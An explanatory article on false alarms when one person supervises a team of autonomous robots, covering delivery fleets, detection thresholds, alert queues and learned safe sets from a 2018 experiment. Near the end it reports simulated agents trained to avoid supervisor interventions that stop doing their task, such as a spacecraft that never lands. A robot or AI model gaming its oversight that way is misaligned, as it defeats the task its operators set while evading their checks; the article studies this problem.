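# False alarms when one person supervises a team of robots

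## One supervisor, many robots: how false alarms arise

In human supervision of a robot team, one person oversees several robots that work by themselves, planning their own routes and steering around the obstacles they detect. The supervisor watches, usually by video, and steps in when a robot gets into trouble, acting as a failsafe when the robot's own safety functions fail. A false alarm occurs when the supervisor turns to a robot that did not need attention. A single false alarm does little harm, but the harm adds up because a person can properly attend to only about one robot at a time, and another robot may fail in the meantime.

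Companies already run sidewalk delivery robots this way. Serve Robotics, an American company that takes orders from platforms such as Uber Eats and DoorDash, had over 2,000 of them at the end of 2025, according to its annual report. The robots travel at up to 11 miles per hour (about 5 m/s), and remote supervisors monitor them over the mobile network. A supervisor might help a robot across an intersection, or take over when it cannot find a way through. One supervisor oversees several deliveries at once, which the company presents as its cost advantage over competitors whose robots need a remote operator.

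Supervising a team of robots differs from driving one remotely, where a person steers a single machine moment by moment. Coco Robotics, another delivery company, relied on remote drivers, but Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reported that its newest model does without them. Field staff, rather than the remote supervisor, pick up robots that have fallen over. The Los Angeles Times' *Delivery robots have his old job* (2026) describes how they clean, charge and rescue the machines, and how they went out in January after a Waymo self-driving car collided with a delivery robot in downtown Los Angeles. The supervisor's job is mostly to look at a video feed and judge whether a robot is about to do something bad.

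Serve Robotics argues for keeping a human supervisor because a robot that is safe without human help takes far more time and money to build than one that can occasionally call on a person, especially for decisions where a mistake would be serious. McClure (2026), in *The Biggest Issues With Delivery Robots Are Exactly What You'd Think*, complains that the robots too often do not understand the rules of the road or the sidewalk, a gap that a person can fill. McPherson (2022), in *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety*, claims that every application of automation so far has had a human backup. Airliners, for example, still carry two pilots after decades of autopilots. Some companies would dispute that this is true of every application. In *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026), Starship Technologies says its fleet of more than 3,000 robots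 makes over 125,000 road crossings a day "without active human supervision", though the word "active" leaves open whether somebody is on call.

In the same report, Serve argues that robots that rely primarily on human oversight cannot reach the highest levels of safety, because people make mistakes. Its robots therefore brake on their own, and will override a supervisor who accidentally steers one towards a collision. But a robot brakes only for what its sensors and software recognise as a danger. The supervisor is most useful in the cases that the robot does not recognise, which are rare and look like ordinary driving at first.

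### Unneeded interventions, false alerts and misses

*Attune* (2026), a paper on the attention of robot operators, compares the two ways people supervise deployed robots. Some supervisors watch the camera feeds continuously and decide for themselves when to act, while others wait for an alert before looking. Both methods produce false alarms, either because the supervisor misjudges the feed or because the system sends an unnecessary alert.

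A supervisor's intervention is unneeded if the robot would have coped without it. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) counted such interventions in an experiment. Participants watched simulated robots cross a screen with ten obstacles. The robots detected and avoided an obstacle 80% of the time and otherwise drove on as if it were not there, so the participant had to notice and remove it before the crash. Participants lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash, so neither doing nothing nor clearing the whole screen was a good strategy. When the robots followed a standard safety controller, participants removed an average of 12.54 obstacles per trial that the robots had already detected and would have avoided.

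The count was possible only because the computer knew what each robot had detected. On a real pavement, a robot that somebody has stopped leaves no record of what it would have done next, and a supervisor may never learn that the intervention was unneeded. Sometimes a person suspects it afterwards. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), an experienced operator who had taken over from an exploring robot conceded that with more patience the robot would probably have gone back to the efficient task on its own. (That intervention was about efficiency. Nobody was in danger.)

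A false alert is a false alarm raised by the machine, which warns the supervisor or asks for help when no help is needed. False alerts become the more common kind of false alarm as teams grow, because nobody can watch twenty video feeds closely. *Genie Centurion* (2025), a system for training robots, at first had an operator watch a single robot and intervene at any error. It later used an automatic monitor to call the operator when needed, so one person could cover several robots. The supervisor in such a system still has to judge whether to believe an alert.

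A miss is a real failure that the supervisor or the detector does not catch in time. This includes a danger that the supervisor sees clearly but half a second too late to prevent.

False alarms may be accepted as a way to avoid misses, but they probably do damage of their own. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI model called Astra supervised a robot that handled objects. Under supervision, the robot failed 11 tasks that it had completed alone, and Astra had intervened in all 11. In three of them, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then held the gripper shut, so the robot could not try again. In another run, Astra seems to have mistaken a working robot for a stalled one, and told it to fetch a spatula it was already using to stir corn. Supervision still did more good than harm, rescuing 35 of the 79 tasks that the robot had failed alone for an identifiable reason. No two runs are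 the same, so some of the 11 interventions may have been responses to real problems. But the stuck gripper was a fault in the tool, and a human supervisor using the same tool would have encountered it too.

### When the supervisor and the robot forecast differently

A supervisor has to predict whether a robot will crash, and the robot's software makes a similar prediction when it determines how late the robot can turn or stop. McPherson attributes false alarms in robot teams to a mismatch between these two predictions.

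A robot moves at 3 m/s towards a parked bicycle and can brake at 3 m/s². Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 m. Suppose it drives efficiently and starts to brake only when it has to, 1.5 m from the bicycle.

The first supervisor believes that the robot brakes at only 1.5 m/s², so she expects it to need 9 ÷ 3 = 3 m to stop. When it passes the 3 m mark at full speed, she concludes that it has not seen the bicycle and stops it. The robot could have driven for another half second before it needed to brake. Her reasoning and arithmetic are sound, but her wrong braking figure will cause an unneeded intervention at every obstacle the robot approaches in this way.

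The second supervisor believes that the robot brakes at 6 m/s² and so can stop within 0.75 m. He never stops a working robot, because it starts braking well before it gets that close to the bicycle. His record looks perfect until a robot fails to see the bicycle. He waits until the robot is 0.75 m away to hit the stop button, and it strikes the bicycle at about 2.1 m/s.

A supervisor who underrates the robot's abilities can raise false alarms, and one who overrates them can miss real problems.

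A supervisor who judges the brakes correctly can still raise false alarms. The example assumed that both supervisors react instantly. If half a second passes between seeing the danger and the brakes taking hold, the robot travels 1.5 m in that time. Even a perfectly informed supervisor then has to act at 3 m, the same distance as the one who underrated the brakes. At 3 m, a robot that has seen the bicycle is still driving straight ahead at full speed, just like one that has not, so the supervisor cannot tell them apart, however well they know the brakes.

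McPherson and colleagues found the cautious pattern in people. Before the main task, they showed each participant a simulated robot that was heading for an obstacle and could steer but not brake, and asked them to intervene when necessary to prevent a crash. Of 440 interventions, 397 came while the robot could still have steered clear. Some of these may not reflect a wrong idea of the steering, since someone whose job is to prevent a crash has good reason to leave a margin. The paper's formal model, which represents the supervisor's beliefs as the set of states he or she considers safe, also allows for a margin.

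The model, however, assumes that people never overestimate a robot's agility, and the researchers excluded participants whose fitted beliefs broke that assumption. This makes false alarms easier to study, but the overconfident supervisors it leaves out are the ones who let robots crash, and the experiment cannot show how common they are.

### What false alarms cost in time

If a supervisor has ten robots and each causes six false alarms an hour, of either kind, the supervisor gets 60 false alarms an hour. At 20 seconds each, they take up 1,200 seconds, or a third of the supervisor's time. If real failures come at random moments, a third of them begin while the supervisor is occupied with a robot that is fine. Halving the alarm rate would reduce that share to a sixth, while doubling the number of robots at the original rate would raise it to two thirds.

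A failure's wait then grows faster than the workload. If the supervisor handles everything in order of arrival, the average wait is ρS ÷ 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy and S is the 20 seconds each alarm takes.

| Team | Share of time busy | Average wait for a new failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 robots, 3 false alarms each per hour | 1/6 | 2 seconds |
| 10 robots, 6 false alarms each per hour | 1/3 | 5 seconds |
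| 20 robots, 6 false alarms each per hour | 2/3 | 20 seconds |

These averages include failures that the supervisor attends to immediately. A robot moving at 3 m/s covers 15 m in five seconds, so if it is about to hit something and has to wait, the supervisor usually responds too late. A wait hardly matters for a robot stuck in a pothole.

All of these numbers are invented. Real ones are hard to find. For example, btw.media's trade article *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* notes that the public record gives no remote-assistance rate for the company's deliveries. The calculation also needs some assumptions, which do not all bias the result in the same direction.

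The estimate of a third assumes that alarms and failures arrive at random, independently of one another. But heavy rain or a street festival may cause problems for half the robots at once. Failures would then tend to begin when the supervisor is already busiest, and the estimate would be too low. It also leaves out the time spent on real failures, which makes the supervisor seem less busy than they are.

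The assumption of a queue has the opposite effect. The calculation assumes that every false alarm waits its turn, which suits alerts, because they stay on the screen, but suits unneeded interventions less well. If the supervisor is looking elsewhere when a working robot nears the bicycle, the robot brakes and the supervisor never makes the unneeded intervention. If all false alarms vanished like this whenever the supervisor was busy, the busy share would be a quarter instead of a third for ten robots, and two fifths instead of two thirds for twenty. A real supervisor would presumably also drop a trivial alarm if he or she saw a crash developing on another screen.

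Separate research covers two further complications. People who get many false alarms may stop believing the true ones, which would add to the misses caused by lack of time. When several supervisors share a larger fleet, whoever is free can handle a failure.

Researchers on surgical robots have put the trade into a formula. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a system that decides when to hand control to a human, and its designers want it to minimise

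FN + P(failure | FP) × FP.

FN is the number of misses (false negatives) and FP is the number of false alarms (false positives). The middle term is the chance that a false alarm leads to a failure elsewhere because it distracted the supervisor from another robot or patient. The formula therefore measures both kinds of error by the failures they cause.

Suppose that each robot in the invented team really fails once in 100 hours. Ten robots then produce one real failure and 600 false alarms every ten hours. The chance that a failure begins during any particular 20-second alarm is 1 in 1,800. Even if every such failure ended badly, it would take 1,800 false alarms, on average, to do as much harm as one missed failure. For a small team, this is a reason to tolerate false alarms. With ten robots, however, false alarms are so frequent that a third of all failures begin during one.

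### Threshold and separation

Deciding how readily a supervisor should step in means setting a threshold. Signal detection theory, the standard account of how people and machines distinguish signal from noise, describes this choice with two quantities.

Each time a robot approaches an obstacle, the supervisor judges how dangerous it looks from its speed, heading and distance. This apparent danger varies among safe robots and among failing ones, but failing robots look more dangerous on average. The threshold is the level of apparent danger at which the supervisor acts. The separation is how different safe and failing robots look. It is usually measured by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the difference between the two groups' average apparent danger divided by the spread within each group. The figures below assume that apparent danger follows a bell curve in each group and that the two curves have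 the same width.

With d′ = 2, a supervisor who wants to catch 95% of failures has to set the threshold so low that 36% of safe approaches also trigger an intervention. Raising the threshold until only 9% do so reduces the share of failures caught to 74%. No threshold achieves both 95% and 9%, because raising it reduces interventions on safe and failing robots alike. With d′ = 3, the supervisor can achieve both without becoming more or less cautious, because failing robots are easier to recognise.

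On those percentages alone, the better threshold at d′ = 2 depends on how much a miss matters. But every false alarm also takes the supervisor away from the other robots, so the time calculation matters too. If the six false alarms per robot per hour come from the low threshold, which catches 95% of failures, the high threshold cuts them to about one and a half. The figures below show the share of real failures that the supervisor catches under each threshold. They count as lost every failure that begins while the supervisor is dealing with a false alarm, which is harsher than reality.

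| Robots | d′ = 2, low threshold | d′ = 2, high threshold | d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 71% | 91% |
| 10 | 63% | 68% | 87% |
| 20 | 32% | 62% | 80% |

With five robots, the supervisor does better to step in readily. With ten, the stricter habit is slightly better, even though it overlooks a quarter of the failures that happen in full view, and with twenty it is far better. The exact crossing point is meaningless given where the numbers came from, but the direction seems robust: the more robots a person supervises, the more it helps to ignore weak signs of danger. The last column is the best in every row. A remedy that only makes supervisors or detectors less sensitive reduces false alarms but increases overlooked failures, and whether that helps overall depends on the size of the team. A remedy that improves separation reduces false alarms without increasing overlooked failures.

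If false alarms fall after a change, a higher threshold and better separation could explain the drop equally well, so the evidence has to include the rate of missed failures too. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tests detectors that read the internal activity of a robot's control software. One detector caught 99% of failures and raised an alarm in 3% of successful runs, while another caught 95% and raised an alarm in 6%. Changing the threshold moves both figures in the same direction, so it can't explain why the first detector did better on both. Even so, the paper treats the two as tied overall, because their scores across all possible thresholds were 0.991 and 0.988, where 1 is perfect, and that difference is well within the margin of error. Both typically raised the alarm after the failure had begun, by a median of 10 steps of the robot's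 control loop for the first and 25 for the second, so a detector with excellent separation can still be too late for the supervisor to do anything.

A detector can also stop separating failures from successes when it is used outside the setting where its developers tested it. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a robot that guides a wire through blood vessels. In simulation, its failure predictors caught 99.3% to 100% of failures. On a physical test bench, the predicted risk still rose before failed runs, but it also rose during successful ones and frequently passed the 50% threshold at which the operator sees a warning. The likely cause, according to the paper, is a difference between the simulation and the bench in device motion, timing or image coordinates. Raising the threshold would remove some false warnings, but also some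 true ones. The paper recommends recalibrating the predictors on physical equipment and setting a threshold for each task before an operator relies on the warnings, and keeping the robot under human supervision until then.

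## Making robots keep to the supervisor's idea of safety

A robot can cause fewer false alarms if it turns or brakes where its supervisor expects it to. Engineers find out how close a robot can get to an obstacle before that supervisor steps in, and they program the robot to avoid obstacles before it gets that close. McPherson and colleagues developed a method for this in 2018. In their one test of it, robots that stayed far from every obstacle, regardless of who was supervising, did at least as well as robots that used the method.

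### The case for changing the robot

When a supervised machine crashes, people often blame the supervisor who failed to step in. McPherson prefers the view of the design researcher Donald Norman, who held that much of what we call human error is ordinary human behaviour that does not suit the machine. A designer who accepts this view will change the machine instead of blaming the supervisor.

People also forecast danger differently, so a correction for the average supervisor would be too much for some and too little for others. McPherson wants engineers to fit the robot to each supervisor "like a glove to a hand". The data for this is easy to collect because halting a robot or taking it over is the most common thing a supervisor does to it. The method needs only the robot's state at the moment the person stepped in, not the recovery that followed or hours of expert driving.

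The strongest argument for this approach is that it helps the supervisor tell robots that are working properly from robots that have missed an obstacle. If the working robots turn early, the supervisor can step in at the same point as before and be right more often.

### Keep-out sets, values and safe sets

The method uses reachability analysis, a part of control theory for working out which situations a machine can still escape. It starts with the keep-out set, K, which contains every state in which the robot is touching an obstacle. A robot just outside K may be moving too fast to turn away, so engineers need a larger region. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) describes this region as the states that lead to harm "despite the robot's best effort".

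To find that region, the mathematics treats the robot's future as a game between two players. One player, the control, steers the robot away from K as well as its steering allows. The other, the disturbance, stands for wind, slippery ground and anything else outside the robot's command, and pushes the robot towards K as hard as the engineers consider possible. Real wind doesn't always push towards K, but a robot that can cope with the worst push can cope with all the others.

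The game gives every state x a value, V(x). Let l(x) be the robot's distance from the edge of the obstacle, counted as negative inside it. V(x) is the smallest l the robot will reach after starting from x if both players do their best. A value of 0.5 m means the robot can always stay at least half a metre from the obstacle. A negative value means no steering can guarantee that the robot avoids a collision. The states with negative values form the backward-reachable set, and all the others form the safe set, Ω. Computing V for every state requires solving a differential equation, which is practical only for fairly simple machines.

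Once engineers have the safe set, they can build a minimally invasive controller. The robot follows any route its planner produces while V is above zero. When V reaches zero, the controller takes over and steers away from the obstacle as hard as necessary until the robot has passed it. This is efficient, and it is safe for every obstacle the robot has detected. It also means the robot doesn't visibly react to an obstacle until the last moment when steering can still avoid it.

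The simulated robots in the 2018 experiment show how this plays out. They moved at a constant 3 units per second, could not brake, and turned at up to 1 radian per second, so their tightest circle had a radius of 3 ÷ 1 = 3 units. Suppose that such a robot heads straight for the centre of a round obstacle, and ignore disturbances. If D is its distance from that centre, R its turning radius and r the radius of the obstacle, then turning as hard as possible gives a closest clearance of

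V = √(D² + R²) − R − r.

The square root is the distance from the centre of the robot's turning circle to the centre of the obstacle. For an obstacle of radius 1, V falls to zero at D = √7, or about 2.6 units. A robot with the standard controller drives straight until V reaches zero.

### The supervisor's own safe set

Research suggests that people predict how objects will move by running a rough simulation in their heads. McPherson and colleagues assume that supervisors judge robots this way, and that a supervisor therefore behaves much like a minimally invasive controller, leaving the robot alone while it seems safe and stepping in at a boundary. The supervisor's boundary may differ from the robot's for three reasons.

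The supervisor may misunderstand how the robot moves, which gives her a different value function, V_S. She may also want a safety margin μ, so that her safe set contains only the states where V_S is at least μ. Because her judgement varies between occasions, the model adds a random error w, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. She steps in when V_S falls to μ + w. The researchers call this model the noisy idealized supervisor.

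If we ignore the noise, an unneeded intervention can occur in any state where V_S(x) ≤ μ but V(x) > 0. In these states, the supervisor believes the robot has come too close to the obstacle, but a robot that has detected the obstacle can still avoid it and will do so.

If a supervisor thinks the robots turn at only 0.75 radians per second, the value the learning method selected for one participant, she expects a turning radius of 4 units. The obstacle sizes and the margin in the table are invented.

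| Who acts | Turning radius assumed | Obstacle radius assumed | Margin | Distance from the obstacle's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with the standard controller | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Supervisor without a margin | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| The same supervisor with a margin | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Robot that treats the obstacle as twice its size | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4.0 |

With her margin, the supervisor steps in at 3.8 units, about four tenths of a second before a working robot would have turned. More of that gap comes from the margin than from her mistake about the steering. Engineers do not have to separate the two, because the method fits both together.

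Shih (2019), in *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, pointed out that the model predicts when a person will step in to save a robot from a stationary obstacle, but not how that person would steer around it or what happens when the other party is also moving. Shih had eight people steer a simulated vehicle past a moving robot, and predicted their steering more accurately when the prediction included reachability values as well as positions and angles. This gives some support to the idea that reachability values capture part of how people see danger, although the participants were driving, not supervising.

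### Learning the set from interventions

Nobody can observe V_S directly, but a computer can record where the supervisor steps in. Take one candidate for her value function, V̂, and work out its value at each of her p intervention points, x₁ to x_p. If the candidate is right, these values should cluster around her margin. The best estimates of the margin and of her variability are then the mean and variance of the values:

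μ̂ = (1/p) Σ V̂(x_j)

σ̂² = (1/p) Σ (V̂(x_j) − μ̂)²

McPherson and colleagues computed a library of candidate value functions in advance, each for a different maximum turning rate between 0 and 3 radians per second, and chose the one that made the recorded interventions most likely. With a bell curve and the two estimates filled in, that is the candidate with the smallest σ̂. The algorithm therefore selects the turning rate that makes the person appear to have stepped in at most nearly the same value each time.

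This comparison is biased towards candidate robots that turn slowly, whatever the person believes, because the same scatter of interventions on the screen gives a smaller spread of values for those candidates. In the example above, interventions at 3.5 and 4.5 units differ in value by 0.80 for a turning radius of 3, but by only 0.71 for a radius of 4. The bias probably does little harm for approaches like those in the data, because the fitted margin still puts the boundary through the middle of the recorded interventions. It could do more harm for approaches from other angles, where the boundary depends on having chosen the right turning rate.

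The method assumes that supervisors never overestimate a robot's agility, and it could be dangerous if they do. A robot fitted to someone who believes it can turn on the spot would start turning too late and hit obstacles it had detected. The algorithm can prevent this by rejecting any candidate whose unsafe region does not contain the true one, and by keeping the estimated margin at or above zero. The researchers excluded participants in the experiment for the same reason.

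An overconfident supervisor of real robots would rarely interrupt them if they used the standard controller, but he would still wait too long to step in when a robot had missed an obstacle. Making the robots keep to his idea of safety would not correct that, because it only changes how they avoid the obstacles they detect.

### Why a fitted robot is easier to judge

McPherson and colleagues prove that, for an idealized supervisor without noise, robots that use her safe set never cause an unneeded intervention. Suppose every robot steers away from the obstacles it has detected as soon as it reaches the boundary of the safe set. A robot that has detected an obstacle will then never cross that boundary. If the supervisor sees a robot cross it, the robot cannot have detected the obstacle, and she is right to intervene.

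The assumption about agility places the supervisor's safe set inside the true one, so a robot that has missed an obstacle crosses her boundary while she can still save it, provided she reacts instantly. She then catches every failure and never disturbs a working robot. Under the standard controller, a robot that has detected the obstacle and one that has not are both driving straight ahead at 3.8 units. After engineers have adapted the robots to her safe set, only the failing robot is still driving straight ahead there, even though her threshold has not changed.

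Real robots and people do not always behave as the proof assumes. A robot that first detects the obstacle at 3.5 units is already past the boundary, so the supervisor will stop it even though it was about to turn. A robot may also detect an obstacle and fail to avoid it because a wheel slips. Even a working robot drives normally until it reaches the boundary, which McPherson concedes informs the supervisor only "at the last possible moment". He addresses motion designed to inform people sooner as a separate problem.

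The biggest problem is noise, because the supervisor's boundary varies from one occasion to the next. If the robot turns exactly at her average boundary, μ, then about half the time her boundary is further out than that and she steps in before the robot turns. Even a perfect fit therefore removes only about half of the interventions that the model was fitted to. The remedy in the paper is to have the robot turn two standard deviations earlier, at μ + 2σ, which should avoid over 97% of them, but in the experiment the robots turned at μ.

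### The 2018 experiment

The researchers recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29. In the first phase, each participant drove a simulated robot from the keyboard for one minute to get a feel for its steering. In the second, the computer learned each participant's safe set from the points where they stepped in to save a single robot. In the third, the main task, they supervised teams of robots that missed 20% of obstacles.

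All the robots in a team used one of three safe sets. The standard set came from the robots' true dynamics and the obstacles' true size. The learned set was the participant's own. The conservative set used the true dynamics but doubled the effective size of every obstacle. Each participant compared all three pairs of teams and filled in a questionnaire after each pair. The researchers balanced the order of the pairs across participants. Removing an obstacle made a new one appear elsewhere, and completed trips earned points.

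The results cover 11 people, presumably because the twelfth had a learned set that broke the assumption about agility.

| Safe set | Unneeded interventions per trial | Observed share of standard | Predicted share of standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 58.3% | 55.4% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 37.3% | 29% |

The choice of safe set had a significant overall effect (F(2,20) = 8.72, p < 0.01). In a follow-up test corrected for multiple comparisons, the learned set (p = 0.0328) and the conservative set (p < 0.01) both did better than the standard set. The learned and conservative sets did not differ significantly.

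The predictions are based on how many of the second phase's 440 interventions came before a working robot would have turned. There were 397 such interventions for the standard set and 115 for the conservative set, and 115 ÷ 397 gives the predicted 29%. The researchers did not count them for the learned set. They reasoned that a boundary through the middle of a person's interventions leaves half of them on each side, so they used 220, and 220 ÷ 397 gives 55.4%.

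The close match for the learned set is therefore almost no evidence that the algorithm found the right turning rate, because any candidate in the library would have given the same prediction once its margin had been fitted. The match does suggest that people stepped in at similar places in a quiet test with one robot and in a busy task with several. The conservative prediction is a better test because it rests on a real count. It implied 3.6 unneeded interventions per trial, but participants made 4.68. One possible reason is that a robot skirting an obstacle stays near the boundary for a while, which gives a wavering supervisor several chances to stop it.

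The change in the robots' motion is enough to explain the improvement. The predictions assume that participants kept stepping in at the same places as before. If participants had instead relaxed because the robots drove more carefully, and let more danger pass before acting, unneeded interventions should have dropped below the predicted level. They stayed slightly above it for both sets.

That evidence is indirect. The researchers counted collisions and completed trips in every trial, which should have provided direct evidence, but they report neither. Without the collision counts, readers can't check whether supervisors caught as many real failures with the learned set as with the standard one, as better separation should have allowed. Counts from a short simulation with 11 young adults would not have settled the matter for delivery robots, but they could have shown whether misses increased.

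### Fitted sets against a plain wide berth

The conservative robots reduced unneeded interventions by 63%, and the learned sets reduced them by 42%. The difference was not significant, but with so few participants, this does not show that the two are equally good. The learned sets may be somewhat worse, and nothing in the results suggests that they are better.

The wide berth is also much simpler, since it needs no record of interventions, library of value functions or assumption about what supervisors believe. It works when a new supervisor comes on shift, whereas a fitted robot has to identify who is watching it. Robots that use the wide berth do not copy anyone's beliefs, so they cannot pick up dangerous ones from an overconfident supervisor.

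Participants also did not report significantly more trust in the robots when the robots used the learned set, which reflected the participants' own idea of safety, than when they used the standard set (F(1,9) = 1.86, p = 0.21). When asked to choose between the learned and conservative sets, participants showed no significant preference (p = 0.8).

The researchers answer that robots fitted to a supervisor's idea of safety take shorter paths. For 9 of the 11 participants, the learned set produced tighter turns around obstacles than the conservative set. Three participants' learned sets resembled the standard one, so keeping robots far from obstacles would send them on long detours to reassure supervisors who were not worried. Three other participants' sets resembled the conservative one, and the remaining five favored gradual turns that began early. The researchers suspect that participants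 cared more about understanding what the robots were doing than about short paths, and that the task gave them too little reason to care about efficiency.

This defence is partly reasonable. Efficiency matters more on a pavement than on a screen with ten obstacles. A delivery robot that keeps twice the usual distance from a parked bicycle may find no way past, so it stops and needs help, which replaces an unnecessary intervention with a necessary one. But the number of completed trips, which would have shown whether tighter turns led to more deliveries, is also missing.

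Turning at μ + 2σ might let fitted robots cause fewer false alarms than the conservative set. If the theory held exactly, about 10 of the 440 interventions would remain, or 0.3 unneeded interventions per trial against 4.68 for the conservative robots. But the fitted robots would have to turn earlier, which would shrink or eliminate their advantage in path length. In the invented example, a supervisor with σ = 0.25 would need robots that turn at about 4.5 units, further out than the 4.0 of the robot that doubles the obstacle's size. The fitted path would stay shorter only for very consistent supervisors.

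A fair comparison would hold one of the two quantities fixed. Researchers could set the width of the generic berth so that its detours are as long on average as those of the fitted robots, and then compare false alarms and collisions. If fitting helps, the fitted robots should do better, because they take longer detours for the supervisors who need them. The 2018 experiment compared one arbitrary width with one arbitrary boundary, so it gives good evidence that robots which turn earlier cause fewer false alarms, but hardly any that robots need to be fitted to individual supervisors.

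A single session also could not show whether the fit lasts. A supervisor who watches robots turn early every day may come to believe that they have to, and start stepping in even earlier. If engineers then refitted the robots to her behavior, the robots would become more cautious still. It is just as possible that a supervisor who never sees a close call would grow calmer and step in later. The model treats the supervisor's beliefs as fixed, so it predicts neither change.

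### Later work on learning from interventions

Researchers have since made extensive use of human interventions, but mostly to train robots to do their tasks. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that most of these training methods still leave it to the operator to watch the robot, choose when to intervene and supply the correction. Its system gives those jobs to a software agent and keeps the human as a backup. None of the later studies discussed here tested one person supervising a team, so the 2018 experiment is the only one covered here that measured how learned safety limits affect a person supervising several robots.

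The nearest successor to this method is *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025). Feldman, Vincent and colleagues show a person examples of a robot at work and ask them to stop any run that becomes unsafe. The system stores the state at each stop and treats a new state as suspect if it is close enough to a stored one. It drops two of the earlier method's shakier assumptions, as it neither needs a model of how the robot moves nor assumes that human error follows a bell curve.

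The system decides what counts as "close enough" using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to give a guarantee about the next one. If the next unsafe state comes from the same source as the stored ones, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with them. The system scores each stored stop by its distance from its nearest neighbour among the others. With 25 stops and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the general method sets the limit at the 24th smallest score, because a new unsafe state will fall within it at least 24 times in 26, or 92% of the time. The lowest miss rate that the method can usefully guarantee depends on the number of examples, and with 25 stops it is 1 in 26, or about 4%.

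The guarantee applies to misses, which the 2018 report left out, but not to false alarms. A region large enough to cover every failure might also cover much ordinary driving. How often that happens depends on how well the chosen measure of distance distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones, which is the problem of separation again. The learned region also reflects the caution of whoever stopped the robot, so learning from a nervous person's stops makes the robot overly cautious too.

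Feldman and colleagues use the suspect region either to trigger a warning or to make the robot switch to a backup plan before it enters. Switching to a backup plan made a small drone fly more safely in 30 flights across six navigation tasks. However, the guarantee applies to the robot's original way of flying. A robot that avoids the region behaves differently, so its remaining failures may occur in new places.

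Both methods assume that a person steps in because the robot is in danger. In a log of real work, that assumption may often be wrong. In *Q-OIL* (2026), for example, eight people with experience of remote operation supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks, and they tended to step in when its progress had stalled. Their corrections were also unreliable, improving on the robot's action in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. This does not conflict with the 2018 finding, because those participants had to prevent crashes, whereas these were helping a robot to learn.

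Learning safe sets from everyday records may require caution. If a supervisor nudges a delivery robot because it is hesitating at a kerb, the algorithm will mark that state as one she considers unsafe. The robot will then become more hesitant around kerbs, and she will have to nudge it more often. A company would need to separate rescues from nudges before fitting a safe set, perhaps by giving supervisors a different button for each.

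Robots that learn to avoid interventions can also fail to do their task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to land under a simulated supervisor who hit an emergency stop whenever it came down too fast near the ground. When the craft learned only to avoid being stopped, it stayed away from the ground and never landed, because the supervisor intervened only near the ground.

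The cure was to keep the craft close to what it already knew. Pronovost and colleagues have it minimise

I + ωK,

where I is the expected rate of interventions, K measures how far the new behaviour departs from an earlier policy that already had some idea of the task, and ω sets how much that departure counts. With this rule, the craft learned to land. It also coped when the simulated supervisor reacted a few steps late, which made the simpler method worse. The earlier policy has to know something useful, though. When the researchers started from one trained on the interventions alone, which succeeded nearly half the time, further training barely changed its performance.

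The design of the 2018 robots kept them from abandoning their task to avoid disturbing the supervisor. Their planner kept steering them toward the goal, and the learned set only limited how close they could go to obstacles. The risk returns if a company rewards its robots directly for not disturbing the supervisor, since a delivery robot, for example, could then avoid raising alarms at road crossings by never crossing a road.

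Turning earlier creates another problem for robots that, unlike the simulated cars, learned to move by copying human demonstrations. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) deals with safety filters, programs such as the minimally invasive controller that override a robot's chosen action when it would break a safety limit. Each override can push a robot trained on demonstrations into situations that its training hardly covered, where it may perform badly. Widening the safety limit to suit a cautious supervisor would presumably make overrides more frequent. Braking along the planned path keeps the robot in situations like those in its training, but does not help when something blocks that path. The proposed solution is to train the robot on demonstrations that complete the same task by different routes, so that it can still carry on with the task after the filter has pushed it aside.

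Engineers could ask people what they want instead of inferring it from the moments when they lose patience. Zhang and Tron (2026) did this in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, for a person steering a single drone with a control that pushes back near obstacles. After a flight, the operator replays the recording and marks, at a few moments, how strong the push should have been. The software then adjusts two numbers, one for the clearance and one for the speed of approach, until its pushes match the operator's marks. It can keep separate numbers for different kinds of obstacle, so an operator can get early warnings near pedestrians without also getting them near walls.

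The operator of that drone stays in full control, so the study doesn't cover unneeded interventions. But a supervisor of delivery robots could replay recorded approaches in the same way and mark where each robot should have started to turn. That would avoid confusing impatience with alarm and replace the single margin of the 2018 model with separate margins for bicycles and children.

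## Helping the supervisor judge robots correctly

Making robots behave in ways a supervisor considers safe doesn't correct her mistakes about what they can do. If she thinks they brake half as well as they do, they have to slow down early at every obstacle. A company could instead use training or a better screen to help her predict the robots' behavior correctly, so that they can keep driving efficiently.

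Correcting a supervisor's judgment of the robots would also help an overconfident supervisor, who waits too long to intervene when a robot has missed an obstacle. Adapting the robots to the supervisor does not reduce this delay.

To forecast well, a supervisor needs to know how the robots drive in general and whether this one has noticed the obstacle ahead. Training can teach her how they drive, but even if she knows exactly how they brake, she may have to act while a working robot and a failing one still look the same. To tell them apart, she needs some sign from the robot, either in the way it moves or on her screen.

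### Why experience may not correct the mistake

A supervisor who underrates the brakes stops a working robot before it starts to brake, so she never sees it brake by itself. When she presses the button because a robot is heading for a bicycle, she sees no crash, whether or not the robot needed her help. She can therefore make a thousand unneeded interventions and still be as cautious as she was on her first day. An overconfident supervisor learns of his mistake from the first crash. People on the job therefore probably learn to step in earlier more readily than they learn to wait.

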